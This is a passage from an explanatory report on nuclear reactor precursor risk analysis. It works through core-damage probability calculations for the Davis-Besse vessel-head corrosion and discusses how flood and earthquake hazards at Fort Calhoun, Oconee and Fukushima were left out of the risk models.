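| 1984–1986 | Four classes of pressurized water reactor and three of boiling water reactor |
| 1987 | Eight classes of pressurized water reactor; revised boiling water classes |
| 1988–1993 | Five classes of pressurized water reactor and three of boiling water reactor |
| 1994 onwards | About 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors |

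The 1982 and 1983 events are missing from the table because the programme skipped them to catch up with newer ones. Analysts assessed them in 1994 with the same models they used for 1993 events.

A standard tree can overstate the risk at a plant with extra equipment, such as Catawba's crossties, and understate it at a plant with an unusual weakness. The operators had an obvious reason to point out overstatements more often than understatements.

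The 1988 models explicitly included pump-seal failure after a blackout, which would tend to raise scores for loss-of-power events. In the illustrative Catawba calculation, the seal-leak sequence makes up nearly half the total. In the same revision, analysts dropped an intermediate outcome called "core vulnerable" and reassigned each of its sequences to either core damage or success, which could raise or lower scores depending on the sequence.

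For 1992 and 1993 events, analysts began to credit backup equipment and procedures that operators had recently added. This lowered scores, sometimes because plants had become safer and sometimes because earlier models had omitted existing equipment. The NRC asked operators for the details. The NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event* (1994), which gave an Arizona plant a draft score to review, noted that US plants had been adding safety equipment and improving their emergency procedures.

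The plant-specific models, which became the SPAR models, added each plant's own systems and more kinds of initiating event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. They were still incomplete in 1997, when Callan reported that the next version needed better models of support systems, such as those that supply cooling water to other safety equipment, and that its completion had slipped from August 1998 to November 2001. *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) used SPAR models with newer data on diesel generators and estimated a lower blackout risk than earlier studies had.

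The probabilities in a more detailed model are harder to estimate because any one plant has had few failures. Sattison writes that a model can be too specific for the available data or too generic to be informative. Ayoub and colleagues returned to generic models to compare events at different plants by the same standard. They recommend these models for estimates to within an order of magnitude. For most safety systems, they give no credit for recovery unless the event report mentions that it was possible.

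### Uncertainty and competing scores

The first Oak Ridge report gave no uncertainty estimate, and after reviewers complained, Cottrell and colleagues included means, variances and ranges in the second. They also tested how the ranking of events changed when they altered β or the numbers they assigned to each class of recovery.

Risk software can now estimate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the score. The analyst gives each important input a range of possible values, and the program draws one value for each, calculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The published score is often the mean of the results, which tends to lie above the median because a few results are usually very high. The choice of average therefore affects the score, as it did in the Lewis group's control-rod example.

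The ranges are partly guesswork. When Ayoub and colleagues had no further information about an input, such as the probability of a human error, they let it vary by a factor of ten and treated all values in that range as equally likely. The NRC therefore tells analysts to identify the main modelling uncertainties and, where possible, rerun the calculation with different assumptions.

A score near a threshold deserves particular caution. Catawba's score was only twice the level for a significant precursor. In the illustrative calculation, halving the failure probability of diesel 2A to 0.025 lowers the total to about 0.001, the threshold for a report to Congress.

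Operators' own calculations provide a partial check. For Catawba, the NRC staff and Duke both found a core damage probability above 10⁻⁴. This is weak agreement, since two results above 10⁻⁴ could still differ by a factor of ten. Duke also compared its analysis of a 1997 event at Oconee 3, another of its South Carolina reactors, with the NRC's. It attributed several differences to "understandable differences in assumptions" and thought neither analysis was in error. However, it objected to a sensitivity test in which the NRC had combined the Oconee 3 fault with a leak from Oconee 2, because the two had occurred at different reactors.

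Operators and the NRC often use similar data and methods, so they can agree and both be wrong. Their estimates can also differ because they measure different things, and this happens even within the NRC. In January 2012, Wolf Creek in Kansas lost grid power for two to three hours. The precursor analysts took the loss of power as given and calculated a CCDP of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The inspection programme instead assessed how much risk the loss of a startup transformer had added, and rated it Yellow, which means less than 10⁻⁴. The results differ by at least a factor of five, even if neither team made a mistake.

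## How a hidden fault is scored: the Davis-Besse reactor head

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for refuelling and inspection. Within weeks, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Analysts score a degraded condition like this, where no initiating event has occurred, by the increase it causes in core damage probability (ΔCDP). This is harder to calculate than the score for Catawba, because they must also estimate how likely an accident was to begin.

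### Added probability and overlapping faults

ΔCDP is the probability of core damage with the fault minus the probability without it, over the period that the fault lasted. When both probabilities are small, this is roughly:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage frequency with the fault − core damage frequency without it) × duration

The subtraction removes the risk the plant would have had without the fault. Unlike a CCDP, the result depends on how often initiating events occur and how long the fault lasted.

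Suppose the plant in the invented event tree, which loses grid power once in ten years, has two diesels that each fail 1 time in 10, independently. One diesel turns out to have been broken for 30 days, and the other was out for maintenance on five of those days. With no working diesel, a loss of grid power leads to core damage 1 time in 50, so the core damage frequency rises from 0.00003 to 0.002 per year. Those five days add 0.000027 to the probability of core damage. On the other 25 days, with one diesel available, the frequency was about 0.0002 per year, which adds 0.000012. The total is about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

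Analysts call overlapping faults windowed events. They divide the period into windows, each with its own combination of faults, and add up the results. If they had scored the two outages separately, each time assuming that the other diesel was available, the scores would have added up to only 0.000017. The five-day overlap accounts for more than two-thirds of the risk.

### What workers found in 2002

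The vessel head at Davis-Besse was an 80-ton steel cap, 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Tubes called nozzles passed through it and housed the mechanisms that moved the control rods. The reactor's coolant contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers three faults that existed at the same time, the most serious of which was in the reactor head. Three nozzles were leaking through lengthwise cracks, and one came loose when workers began to repair it. They found a cavity around it that went all the way through the carbon steel, leaving only the vessel's stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says the lining was less than a third of an inch thick and had a slight bulge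 with signs of cracking. The lining was not designed to hold pressure.

In September 2002 the operator, FirstEnergy, reported a problem with the emergency sump, a pit that collects leaked water. After a large leak, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate water from the sump through the core. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the screen over the sump and stopped both trains of emergency cooling.

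A month later FirstEnergy found a design fault in the high-pressure injection pumps, which lubricated a bearing with the water they were pumping. If the pumps drew water from the sump, even a small amount of fibrous debris could ruin them, and tests later confirmed this.

The sump and pump faults dated from the plant's construction. FirstEnergy estimated that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The NRC scored only the last year, from February 2001 to February 2002. The score is therefore easy to compare with an annual core damage frequency, but it omits any risk from earlier years. For the head, that omission probably matters little, because the cavity must have been smaller then.

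### Estimating the chance of a leak

The cladding held until the plant shut down. The analysts treated this as one possible outcome and estimated how likely a worse one was, as they did with the diesel that worked at Catawba.

A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did this by simulation. They started with expert elicitation, which turns specialists' judgements into probability distributions. The experts judged how large the cavity had been a year before its discovery and how long the flaw had existed. The team combined these judgements with distributions for the growth rates of cracks and cavities. A computer program then drew values at random many times to produce a range of cavities that the plant might have had by February 2002. The team compared each cavity with the strength of the metal to see whether the head would have failed and how big the hole would have been.

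In the best-estimate version, the head survived the year in 80 percent of cases. It developed a small leak in 17 percent, a medium leak in 0.5 percent and a large leak in 2.6 percent. The NRC added another 1 percent chance that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head and leave a medium-sized hole. The plant's ordinary frequency of large leaks, mostly from broken pipes, was 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so the corrosion had raised it about 5,000-fold.

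Some physical evidence for the cladding's strength came from Oak Ridge, which burst 11 discs of cladding cut from the vessel of a cancelled plant (Thadani, 2004, *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*). The tests showed that cracked cladding tears at a lower pressure than its strength alone would suggest. The cladding at Davis-Besse had a network of cracks about two inches long and up to 0.1 inches deep. Using a detailed model of the cavity, engineers estimated that this cladding would have burst at 2,700 to 3,300 pounds per square inch, above the operating pressure of 2,165. It showed no sign that tearing had begun.

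How much longer it would have lasted was less certain. According to GAO, an internal NRC memo from early 2003 put the remaining time at at least 12 months. After the tests, Thadani estimated 2 to 13 months, with a median of 5. His estimate assumed that the cavity was still growing, though nobody knew whether it was, and the growth rates came from expert opinion because there was too little data.

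The size of the leak was also hard to predict. The Oak Ridge team ran nine versions of the simulation with different assumptions. The chance of a leak was similar in all of them, between 14 and 25 percent, but the chance of a large leak ranged from 0.003 to 8.6 percent. This wide range is a serious weakness because large leaks contribute most of the best-estimate score.

### From a leak to core damage

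The NRC put these leak frequencies into its SPAR model of the plant. For a large leak it used 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 0.026 over a full year. In the leading sequence, the reactor shuts down and the emergency systems inject water, but cooling fails when the pumps have to draw water from the sump.

This can happen in two main ways. Debris may block the sump screen, with probability 0.2, and the pumps may then be unable to work with the reduced flow, with probability 0.8. Alternatively, the operators may fail to switch the pumps to the sump, with probability 0.01. The contribution of large leaks is therefore:

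0.026 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0045

The published figure is 0.0044. The 0.8 is labeled in the model as a failure by operators to recover the sump, but it mostly reflects whether the pumps could keep running. The analysts gave no credit for clearing the screen, because the plant had no way to flush it. They also gave no credit for refilling the storage tank, because the staff were not trained to do so after a blockage.

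The same method gives the other main contributions.

| Leak | Frequency per year | Further failures needed for core damage | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.026 | Sump blocked and pumps cannot cope (0.16), or operators fail to switch to the sump (0.01) | 0.0044 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Operators fail to cool the reactor quickly (0.06); debris ruins the high-pressure pumps (1) | 0.0009 |
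| Medium | 0.015 | Mainly sump blocked (0.03) and pumps cannot cope (0.5) | 0.0003 |
| Small | 0.17 | Operators fail to cool the reactor (0.001); debris ruins the high-pressure pumps (1) | 0.0002 |
| Other sequences | | | 0.0004 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0062** |

Without the faults, the probability of core damage over the year would have been 0.00006. Subtracting this from the probability with the faults gives a ΔCDP of 0.0061, which the NRC published as 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. Small leaks were by far the most likely but added little to the risk, because they would have washed less debris into the sump. The plant had about a 1 in 5 chance of a leak during the year, and a leak would have had about a 3 percent chance of leading to core damage.

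The score was six times the level for a significant precursor. When the NRC (2004) released its preliminary analysis, which gave the same score, it counted 18 significant precursors since 1979 and ranked only four of them above this one. The highest was the Three Mile Island accident, and the next was a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse itself in 1985.

The analysts thought that any failure probability from 0.1 to 0.4 was reasonable for the sump. They took the geometric mean, as Rasmussen's team had done for its control rods, and got 0.2. The choice of mean matters much less here than it did for the control rods because the range is narrow. Using the arithmetic mean, 0.25, would raise the contribution of large leaks by only about a quarter.

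### More than the sum of the faults

The analysts had no probability distributions for the most important inputs, so they could not calculate an uncertainty range for the score. Instead, they varied the assumptions about one part of the problem at a time. They also scored each fault as if it were the only one.

| Case | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| All faults, best estimate | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| All faults, different leak assumptions | 3 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻² |
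| All faults, different sump assumptions | 2 × 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻² |
| All faults, different pump assumptions | 5 × 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Corroded head alone | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ (best estimate 6 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Sump debris alone | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ (up to 7 × 10⁻⁵ if the sump always fails) |
| Pump fault alone | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every case that includes all the faults is above 10⁻³, so the event's status as a significant precursor is fairly secure. Its exact score is uncertain, because the top of the sump range, which the NRC considered unrealistic, is about 20 times the bottom.

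The best estimates for the separate faults add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the combined score. The gap arises because core damage usually required both a leak and a failure of the equipment that deals with leaks, so the probabilities multiply. The effect is clearest for a large leak followed by a blocked sump:

- With the corroded head alone, the leak frequency is 0.026 and the sump fails 5 times in 100,000, which gives 0.0000013.
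- With the faulty sump alone, the leak frequency is 0.000005 and the sump fails 16 times in 100, which gives 0.0000008.
- With both faults, the result is 0.026 × 0.16, or 0.0042.

For this sequence, the risk from the two faults together is about 2,000 times the sum of their separate risks. The ratio for the whole plant is only ten because the corroded head could also lead to core damage without involving the sump or the pump fault, such as through an operator's mistake.

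This is also why the precursor score differs so much from the inspection findings, which were Red for the head, Yellow for the sump and White for the pumps. The NRC explained that inspectors usually rate such faults one at a time, to show how much each matters, while precursor analysts score the plant in its actual condition. A reader could not see the tenfold difference from the three findings alone.

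### An error in the standard model

Some of this difference came from a correction to the model. Before 2002, the SPAR model of every pressurized water reactor used a sump failure probability of 5 in 100,000. The figure came from a 1989 risk study of the Sequoyah plant. WASH-1400 had used 1 in a million, with little explanation.

Both figures had attracted little attention because they hardly affected the results. Rasmussen's team had varied its figure by a factor of 100 and seen no change in the estimated risk, because large leaks were so rare in the models that the sump was almost never needed.

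In August 2002, a month before FirstEnergy reported its sump problem, the NRC published estimates of the probability that sump blockage would cause failure after a large leak at 69 pressurized water reactors. For most of them, it was between 0.4 and 0.9. Davis-Besse had less fibrous insulation than most, but the precursor analysts still used 0.6 for an ordinary large leak, even without the loose paint and extra debris. That was 12,000 times the standard figure, yet it raised the plant's estimated core damage frequency by only about a tenth, to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The error became important only when another fault made large leaks much more likely.

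The sensitivity cases allow a rough division of the score between the plant's faults and the model's error.

| Assumptions | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Corroded head; standard sump figure; sound pumps | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Add the pump fault | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Replace the standard sump figure with the newer research | 2 × 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Add the loose paint and debris at Davis-Besse | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The new sump research could therefore account for as much as a third of the final score. The correction also applied to other plants with no known head corrosion. Precursor analysis is supposed to reveal such gaps in risk models, but here separate research had already found the problem, and the Davis-Besse analysis showed how much it could matter.

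The NRC had publicly expressed less concern about sump blockage. *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes a blocked sump as unlikely to be a significant threat, because the hole would have been fairly small and there was no fibrous insulation near the head. It adds that the injection systems could handle a break 20 times as large. The 2005 analysts accounted for the lack of insulation by using a blockage probability of 0.2 for a leak in the head, rather than 0.6 or more. That probability may count as "unlikely", but it is far too high for the last line of defence, and sump blockage still made up about 70 percent of their total risk estimate.

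### The 2001 decision to keep the plant running

The NRC had estimated the risk at Davis-Besse once before anyone knew about the cavity. In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found at a similar plant, it asked operators to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to run Davis-Besse until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but in late November the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February.

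GAO reconstructed the risk estimate from NRC records. NRC staff estimated that a cracked nozzle would break off and cause a medium leak with a frequency of 1 in 50 per year. They used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the probability that such a leak would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives an added core damage frequency of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 18,500 per year. Over the seven weeks of extra operation, the added risk is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the staff rounded to 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000.

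At the deciding meeting, a senior manager asked the staff whether they could accept the February date, and three objected. The manager then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. It is unclear how much the risk estimate influenced them. Some officials told GAO that they had relied on it heavily, and one reported ignoring it.

GAO hired three nuclear engineering professors to review the estimate. They mainly criticised it for covering only cracks running around a nozzle, which could make the nozzle break off, and ignoring corrosion of the head. They also objected that NRC staff had not analysed the uncertainty. The staff believed their results were accurate to within a factor of two or three but gave no basis for this.

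The professors also thought the risk exceeded the NRC's own guidelines, under which it would not normally approve a change that adds 10⁻⁵ or more per year to core damage frequency. The NRC replied that the proper figure was the annual average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, because the plant would run for only 13 percent of the year. GAO's consultants compared this to a driver who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour. GAO found no sign that the NRC had used the averaged figure before February 2004.

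The consultants had the stronger argument, because averaging over a longer period can make any brief risk look small. But the dispute was about which limit applied, and it did not affect the probability of core damage over the seven weeks. The NRC itself estimated that probability at five times the threshold for a precursor. The agency had in effect approved a degraded condition that would have counted as a precursor under its own programme.

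The 2001 figure has held up well as an estimate of the risk from nozzles breaking off. The precursor analysts later scored that risk alone at 6 × 10⁻⁶ for six weeks, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a full year. The NRC has argued that the cracks found in 2002 matched the staff's assumptions and so supported the decision. But broken nozzles were a small part of the danger. Scored over the same year, the corroded head alone posed about ten times the nozzle risk, and the total with the pump and sump faults was more than 100 times the nozzle risk.

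It is harder to judge whether the staff should have allowed for corrosion. The NRC pointed out that leaks at six similar plants had left only dry boric acid crystals, which do not corrode steel, and that it depended on operators for accurate information. FirstEnergy's account of its past inspections did not match what a task force later found. GAO replied that the danger was known. Laboratory tests in 1987 had shown boric acid corroding carbon steel at almost five inches a year, and in a 1994 memo the NRC had accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, although it expected the corrosion to take at least six to nine years to become serious.

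Nobody had predicted a cavity of this size, but the staff could still have included the possibility in their estimate. Based on the later score for the head alone, giving corrosion this severe a 1 in 10 chance would have added 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. That would have doubled their estimate, even if they assumed the sump and pumps were sound.

### How fast the cavity grew

FirstEnergy later disputed the history behind the score. *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10* (Powers, 2007), which was sent to the NRC, contains part of a study that the consulting firm Exponent wrote in 2006. Exponent concluded that most of the cavity formed between October or November 2001 and February 2002, whereas FirstEnergy's own investigation in 2002 had concluded that the leak went on for years.

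Exponent's argument began with tests at Argonne National Laboratory on metal from the leaking nozzle. Cracks in this metal grew three to four times as fast as FirstEnergy had assumed, so the leak could have started much later. In Exponent's reconstruction, a small cavity grew downwards until it met the crack in the nozzle, then uncovered a second large crack in the weld below. The leak increased eightfold, to 0.16 gallons a minute, and a mixture of fast-moving water and hot acid removed most of the steel within a few months.

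The crack-growth measurements are strong evidence that the original timeline needed revision. The rest of the case for a late start depends on computer models of the flow inside the cavity, and some older observations are hard to reconcile with it. GAO's consultants noted that the boric acid deposits at the plant had turned rust-coloured in June 1999, and an engineer showed an NRC inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the head during the 2000 refuelling. FirstEnergy also had an interest in the conclusion, because Exponent used the late start to argue that no inspection in 2000 could have found the cavity.

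If Exponent was right, it is unclear how the precursor score would change. The head would have been dangerously thin for only a few months of the year that the NRC scored, which would lower the risk. But a cavity that grew this fast could also have reached bursting size sooner, unless its growth was already slowing as the walls moved away from the jet. The NRC had thought new information was unlikely to change its conclusions much, although it had not tested how the score would change with different experts or a different date of discovery.

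The timelines differ more clearly in what they imply about the 2001 decision. On the older timeline, the cavity was already large by the end of December, and seven more weeks of operation enlarged it only modestly. On Exponent's timeline, much of the damage could have occurred during those extra weeks, which FirstEnergy had requested.

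## Floods and earthquakes missing from the models before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. By then the US precursor programme had been running for more than 30 years, but its models mostly covered accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant or on the grid. They largely left out external hazards such as earthquakes, floods and high winds, which can disable several systems at once.

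### Why external hazards are hard to score

A flood can be an extreme common cause of failure. If water fills a basement that holds two diesel generators, both almost always fail, and the pumps and electrical panels next door may fail too. In the invented event tree for a loss of grid power, core damage had a frequency of about 0.00003 per year. A flood that fills the basement once in 10,000 years and leads to core damage half the time would add 0.00005 per year, more than all the ordinary power failures combined.

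Analysts also have few small events from which to estimate how often a large one occurs. If operators test their diesel generators every month, a hundred plants with two generators each produce 2,400 results a year. A river has only one highest level a year, and analysts cannot tell directly from a century of records how often a 1-in-10,000-year flood occurs. Combining data from many plants helps less for floods than for generators, because each site has its own river, dams or coastline.

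A weak flood barrier also looks harmless until water reaches it. In *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding*, an NRC staff study of dam failures, Perkins, Bensi and colleagues (2011) noted that the dikes, flood doors and other barriers at most plants had never been exposed to a flood, and warned against assuming that they would always work. A diesel generator with a similar defect would probably fail a test eventually and might produce an event report.

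The scoring rules can also understate the risk revealed by a near-miss flood. Analysts account for the chance that equipment that worked could have failed, but they take the initiating event as it happened, without considering that it could have been worse. If a river crests a foot below the door of the diesel room, the two diesels keep their ordinary failure probabilities and the score is low, even though slightly more rain would have disabled both.

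### What the US programme covered

According to the NRC, precursor analysts historically considered external hazards only when one had caused a reactor trip or when the plant had a fault related to a specific hazard, such as a degraded fire barrier. For any other degraded condition, they estimated only the risk from internal events, because the SPAR models of many plants did not include external hazards. The estimate for a broken diesel generator, for example, left out the chance of an earthquake during the weeks it was broken.

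Hazards that tripped reactors did produce many precursors. In the ten fiscal years to 2014, the NRC counted 27 precursors in which a plant lost all grid power, and external hazards caused 12 of them. Two tornadoes caused five, other storms four, a 2011 earthquake in Virginia two and Hurricane Katrina one. Of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, Hunter attributed only five to natural phenomena, mostly hurricanes and high winds.

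Most of these events damaged the grid and left the plants' own safety equipment intact, so they provide little evidence about a flood that reaches the diesels. At the five sites with more than one reactor, every reactor lost power, which shows that a hazard can affect neighbouring reactors together. Scoring each reactor separately can miss a shared weakness. For example, the staff at Catawba in 1996 drew power from the reactor next door, which would not have been possible if the same event had cut off both.

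The models also had gaps other than external hazards. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of the more serious US precursors from 2000 to 2010. The paper does not separate external hazards from other omissions.

### Le Blayais and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

On 27 December 1999 a severe storm flooded part of Le Blayais, a plant on the Gironde estuary in France. Perkins and colleagues report that its dikes were too low and had the wrong shape. Water entered underground rooms at Units 1 and 2, submerged the motors of an essential service water pump and reached rooms full of electrical equipment. The flood warning system was inadequate, and the staff had trouble detecting water in the affected rooms. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a publication critical of the industry, adds that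 the flood reached the safety injection pumps and the containment spray system at both reactors.

The event received a Level 2 rating on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. The scale classifies events by severity and does not give a probability of core damage, so the rating did not measure how close the plant had come to an accident.

French engineers took the flood as a warning about other plants. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) says that it called into question the assumptions behind France's flood protection. According to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, the later reassessments cover combinations of causes such as high rivers, storms, rising groundwater and the failure of structures that hold back water.

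On 16 July 2007, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Japan. The plant has seven reactors and belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. The shaking exceeded the design level, by more than a factor of two at one reactor, and a transformer caught fire. The operating reactors shut down safely, and none suffered core damage. The safety equipment had evidently been stronger than its design required, but the estimate of how hard the ground could shake had been far too low. Tsunami hazards could be underestimated too, but the equipment's extra strength could not be relied on in a flood, because equipment that tolerates extra shaking may still fail as soon as it is under water.

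### Precursor programmes in other countries

France and Germany also analyse precursors, but Wheatley and colleagues found that the figures, methods and aims differ enough that comparison is difficult. Unusually, the US programme publishes its results openly. For other countries, Wheatley and colleagues converted INES levels into core-damage probabilities, which they describe as very imprecise.

By one estimate, core damage frequency since the Three Mile Island accident has been around 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year both in the United States and in northern and western Europe and Canada combined. The estimate for eastern Europe, over its full operating history, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ even without Chernobyl. Japan, Korea and India would have been close to the western figures without the external events in Japan, including those at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Fukushima.

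This comparison shows how much external hazards can matter, but it does not show that precursors would have revealed the danger in advance. The high Japanese figure includes the 2011 accident itself. It also depends on an INES conversion, which treats a flood that nearly disabled a plant the same as a less dangerous event at the same level.

### Fort Calhoun's sandbags

NRC inspectors found a serious flood weakness at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant before floodwater reached it. The plant stood on the Missouri River north of Omaha, Nebraska, on ground not much higher than the river's normal level. Perkins and colleagues compared its defences with several flood levels.

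| Feet above sea level | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 1,004 | Ground level at the plant |
| 1,006 | Flood level in the plant's design |
| 1,007 | Limit of permanent protection |
| 1,008 | Flood cuts off grid power and disables the water intake |
| 1,009.3 | US Army Corps of Engineers' 1993 estimate of the probable maximum flood, with no dam failure |
| 1,009.5 | Limit of protection with floodgates installed |
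| 1,010 | Plant loses all its normal equipment |
| 1,011 | Water enters the diesel generator rooms |
| 1,014 | Level to which procedures promised protection |

Above 1,009.5 feet, protection depended on staff stacking sandbags on top of the floodgates. According to the NRC's *Closure Memorandum* (Robles, 2012), the staff could not complete this procedure when inspectors asked for a demonstration in September 2009, because the gates were too narrow to hold enough sandbags against four feet of water. The NRC rated the problem Yellow in 2010, for a ΔCDP of at least 10⁻⁵.

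The operator disputed the NRC's estimate of the risk. *The NRC In Action* (Lochbaum, 2011), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the two sides' figures. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 100 percent for floods above 1,010 feet. The operator put it at 19 percent for floods up to 1,010.8 feet and 23.9 percent for floods between 1,010.8 and 1,014 feet. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, quotes an NRC estimate that core damage could follow a blackout within 15 to 18 hours if nobody could supply water to the steam generators. The dispute was therefore largely about how much a crew could do at a flooded plant in that time.

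If floods above 1,010 feet made up most of the risk, the NRC's Yellow rating implies they occur once every 10,000 to 100,000 years. With the operator's probabilities, the same floods would give a ΔCDP of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding might have been only White. Both calculations depended on a flood frequency that nobody could check against experience. The NRC's rating excluded upstream dam failures, so it probably understated the risk.

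In response to the finding, workers obtained more portable pumps and made new flood plates to protect against floods up to 1,014 feet, according to Lochbaum. The Missouri River flooded the site in the summer of 2011. Lochbaum credited the NRC with reducing the danger but did not claim that its actions had prevented an accident.

A different fault at Fort Calhoun scored higher. In June 2011, while the reactor was shut down, an electrical breaker caught fire. The NRC found that a poor modification had left nine breakers prone to fire, especially in a relatively minor earthquake, and rated the problem Red, with a score of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Much of the concern was that an earthquake could affect several breakers at once.

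### Oconee and the dam upstream

The Oconee plant in South Carolina stands beside Lake Keowee, downstream of the Jocassee Dam, which holds back water about 300 feet higher. Perkins and colleagues describe a sequence in which the dam fails suddenly, the flood wave overtops the defences around Lake Keowee, water covers the plant yard, and the plant loses both grid and station power. Oconee has a Standby Shutdown Facility with its own flood protection, but in a 1992 study the plant's operator, Duke, calculated flood heights above that protection. The flood levels in the plant's licensing basis, the conditions it must satisfy, did not account for failure of the dam.

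In a 1995 risk study, Duke estimated that the dam would fail at random 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per year and that the resulting floods would cause core damage 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per year, so about half of these failures would lead to core damage. Duke concluded that flooding was not a severe vulnerability because its estimated core-damage frequency was similar to those of other hazards, such as fires and earthquakes.

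NRC staff later estimated a dam failure rate about ten times higher than Duke's. Part of the difference may come from overtopping, which the NRC's data included but Duke left out. Neither estimate covered failures caused by earthquakes. If half of the failures still led to core damage, the flood risk would be about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, slightly more than the core damage frequency that the NRC calculated for Davis-Besse without its faults.

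The NRC turned its attention to Oconee after its staff found that workers had run temporary cables through an opening in the flood wall. Analysts could in principle score this fault, but the score would be proportional to the frequency of dam failure, so a tenfold disagreement about that frequency could shift the result by a whole colour band.

Perkins and colleagues concluded that the operators' safety reports and 1990s hazard studies would probably not have revealed the problem at either Oconee or Fort Calhoun. Inspectors had to examine the actual defences at both plants. Concern had already spread to other sites before Fukushima. PEER, a campaign group, obtained a July 2010 NRC memo that rated six plants as highly vulnerable to dam failure: Oconee, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One, McGuire, South Texas and Watts Bar. In August 2010 the NRC accepted dam failure for review as a possible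 generic issue, a safety problem common to several plants. The NRC was also re-examining earthquake hazards by then.

### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

TEPCO also had warnings about Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's designers in the 1960s had assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and in 2002 the company raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The same year, a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied that conclusion to the plant and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, higher than the ground under the main reactor buildings of Units 1 to 4, which was 10 metres above the sea.

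TEPCO managers considered the assumption behind the calculation too uncertain and asked a committee of Japan's civil engineering society to study it. The company had built no new defences by March 2011. Meanwhile, geologists had found evidence that a tsunami in 869 reached far inland on the same coast, which made the high estimate harder to dismiss.

The 2011 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. The three reactors that had been operating lost cooling, and their cores melted.

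Fukushima Daini, a few miles to the south, also flooded badly but avoided core damage. One of its four external power lines survived, which allowed the operators to keep control. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near miss and credit the operators with outstanding accident management.

A precursor analyst could not reasonably give the surviving line its ordinary failure probability, because the earthquake had just damaged the grid that supplied it. Any realistic analysis would have to treat the lines as exposed to the same cause. As an invented example, suppose the line had a 1 in 2 chance of failing and, if it failed, the staff would have lost a core half the time. The CCDP would be 0.25, more than 100 times Catawba's.

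### Was the method wrong or unused?

One reading of the Fukushima accident is that analysts never applied the method to the right hazard. An event tree can start with a flood or an earthquake. The risk model of Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has more than 200 initiating events, including 26 earthquakes, three aircraft crashes and one case of heavy rain. The NRC could also score a weak flood defence at Fort Calhoun once inspectors had found it.

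The same calculation could have been done for Daiichi. Suppose a tsunami high enough to flood the buildings comes once in 1,000 years and leads to core damage half the time. One year of exposure would then score 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is an important precursor by the NRC's definition. If such a tsunami comes only once in 100,000 years, the score falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶. TEPCO had an estimate of the wave's height, but its managers doubted that such a wave was realistic, and precursor analysis could not have settled whether it was.

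The other reading is that precursor analysis was unsuited to finding the problem. It usually begins with an event or a fault, and Daiichi's low ground was neither. ΔCDP counts only the risk that a fault adds, so it would be zero for a plant that met its design level of 5.7 metres, even if that level should have been 15 metres. The same limitation applied to Oconee until workers opened a hole in its wall, which gave analysts a fault to assess.

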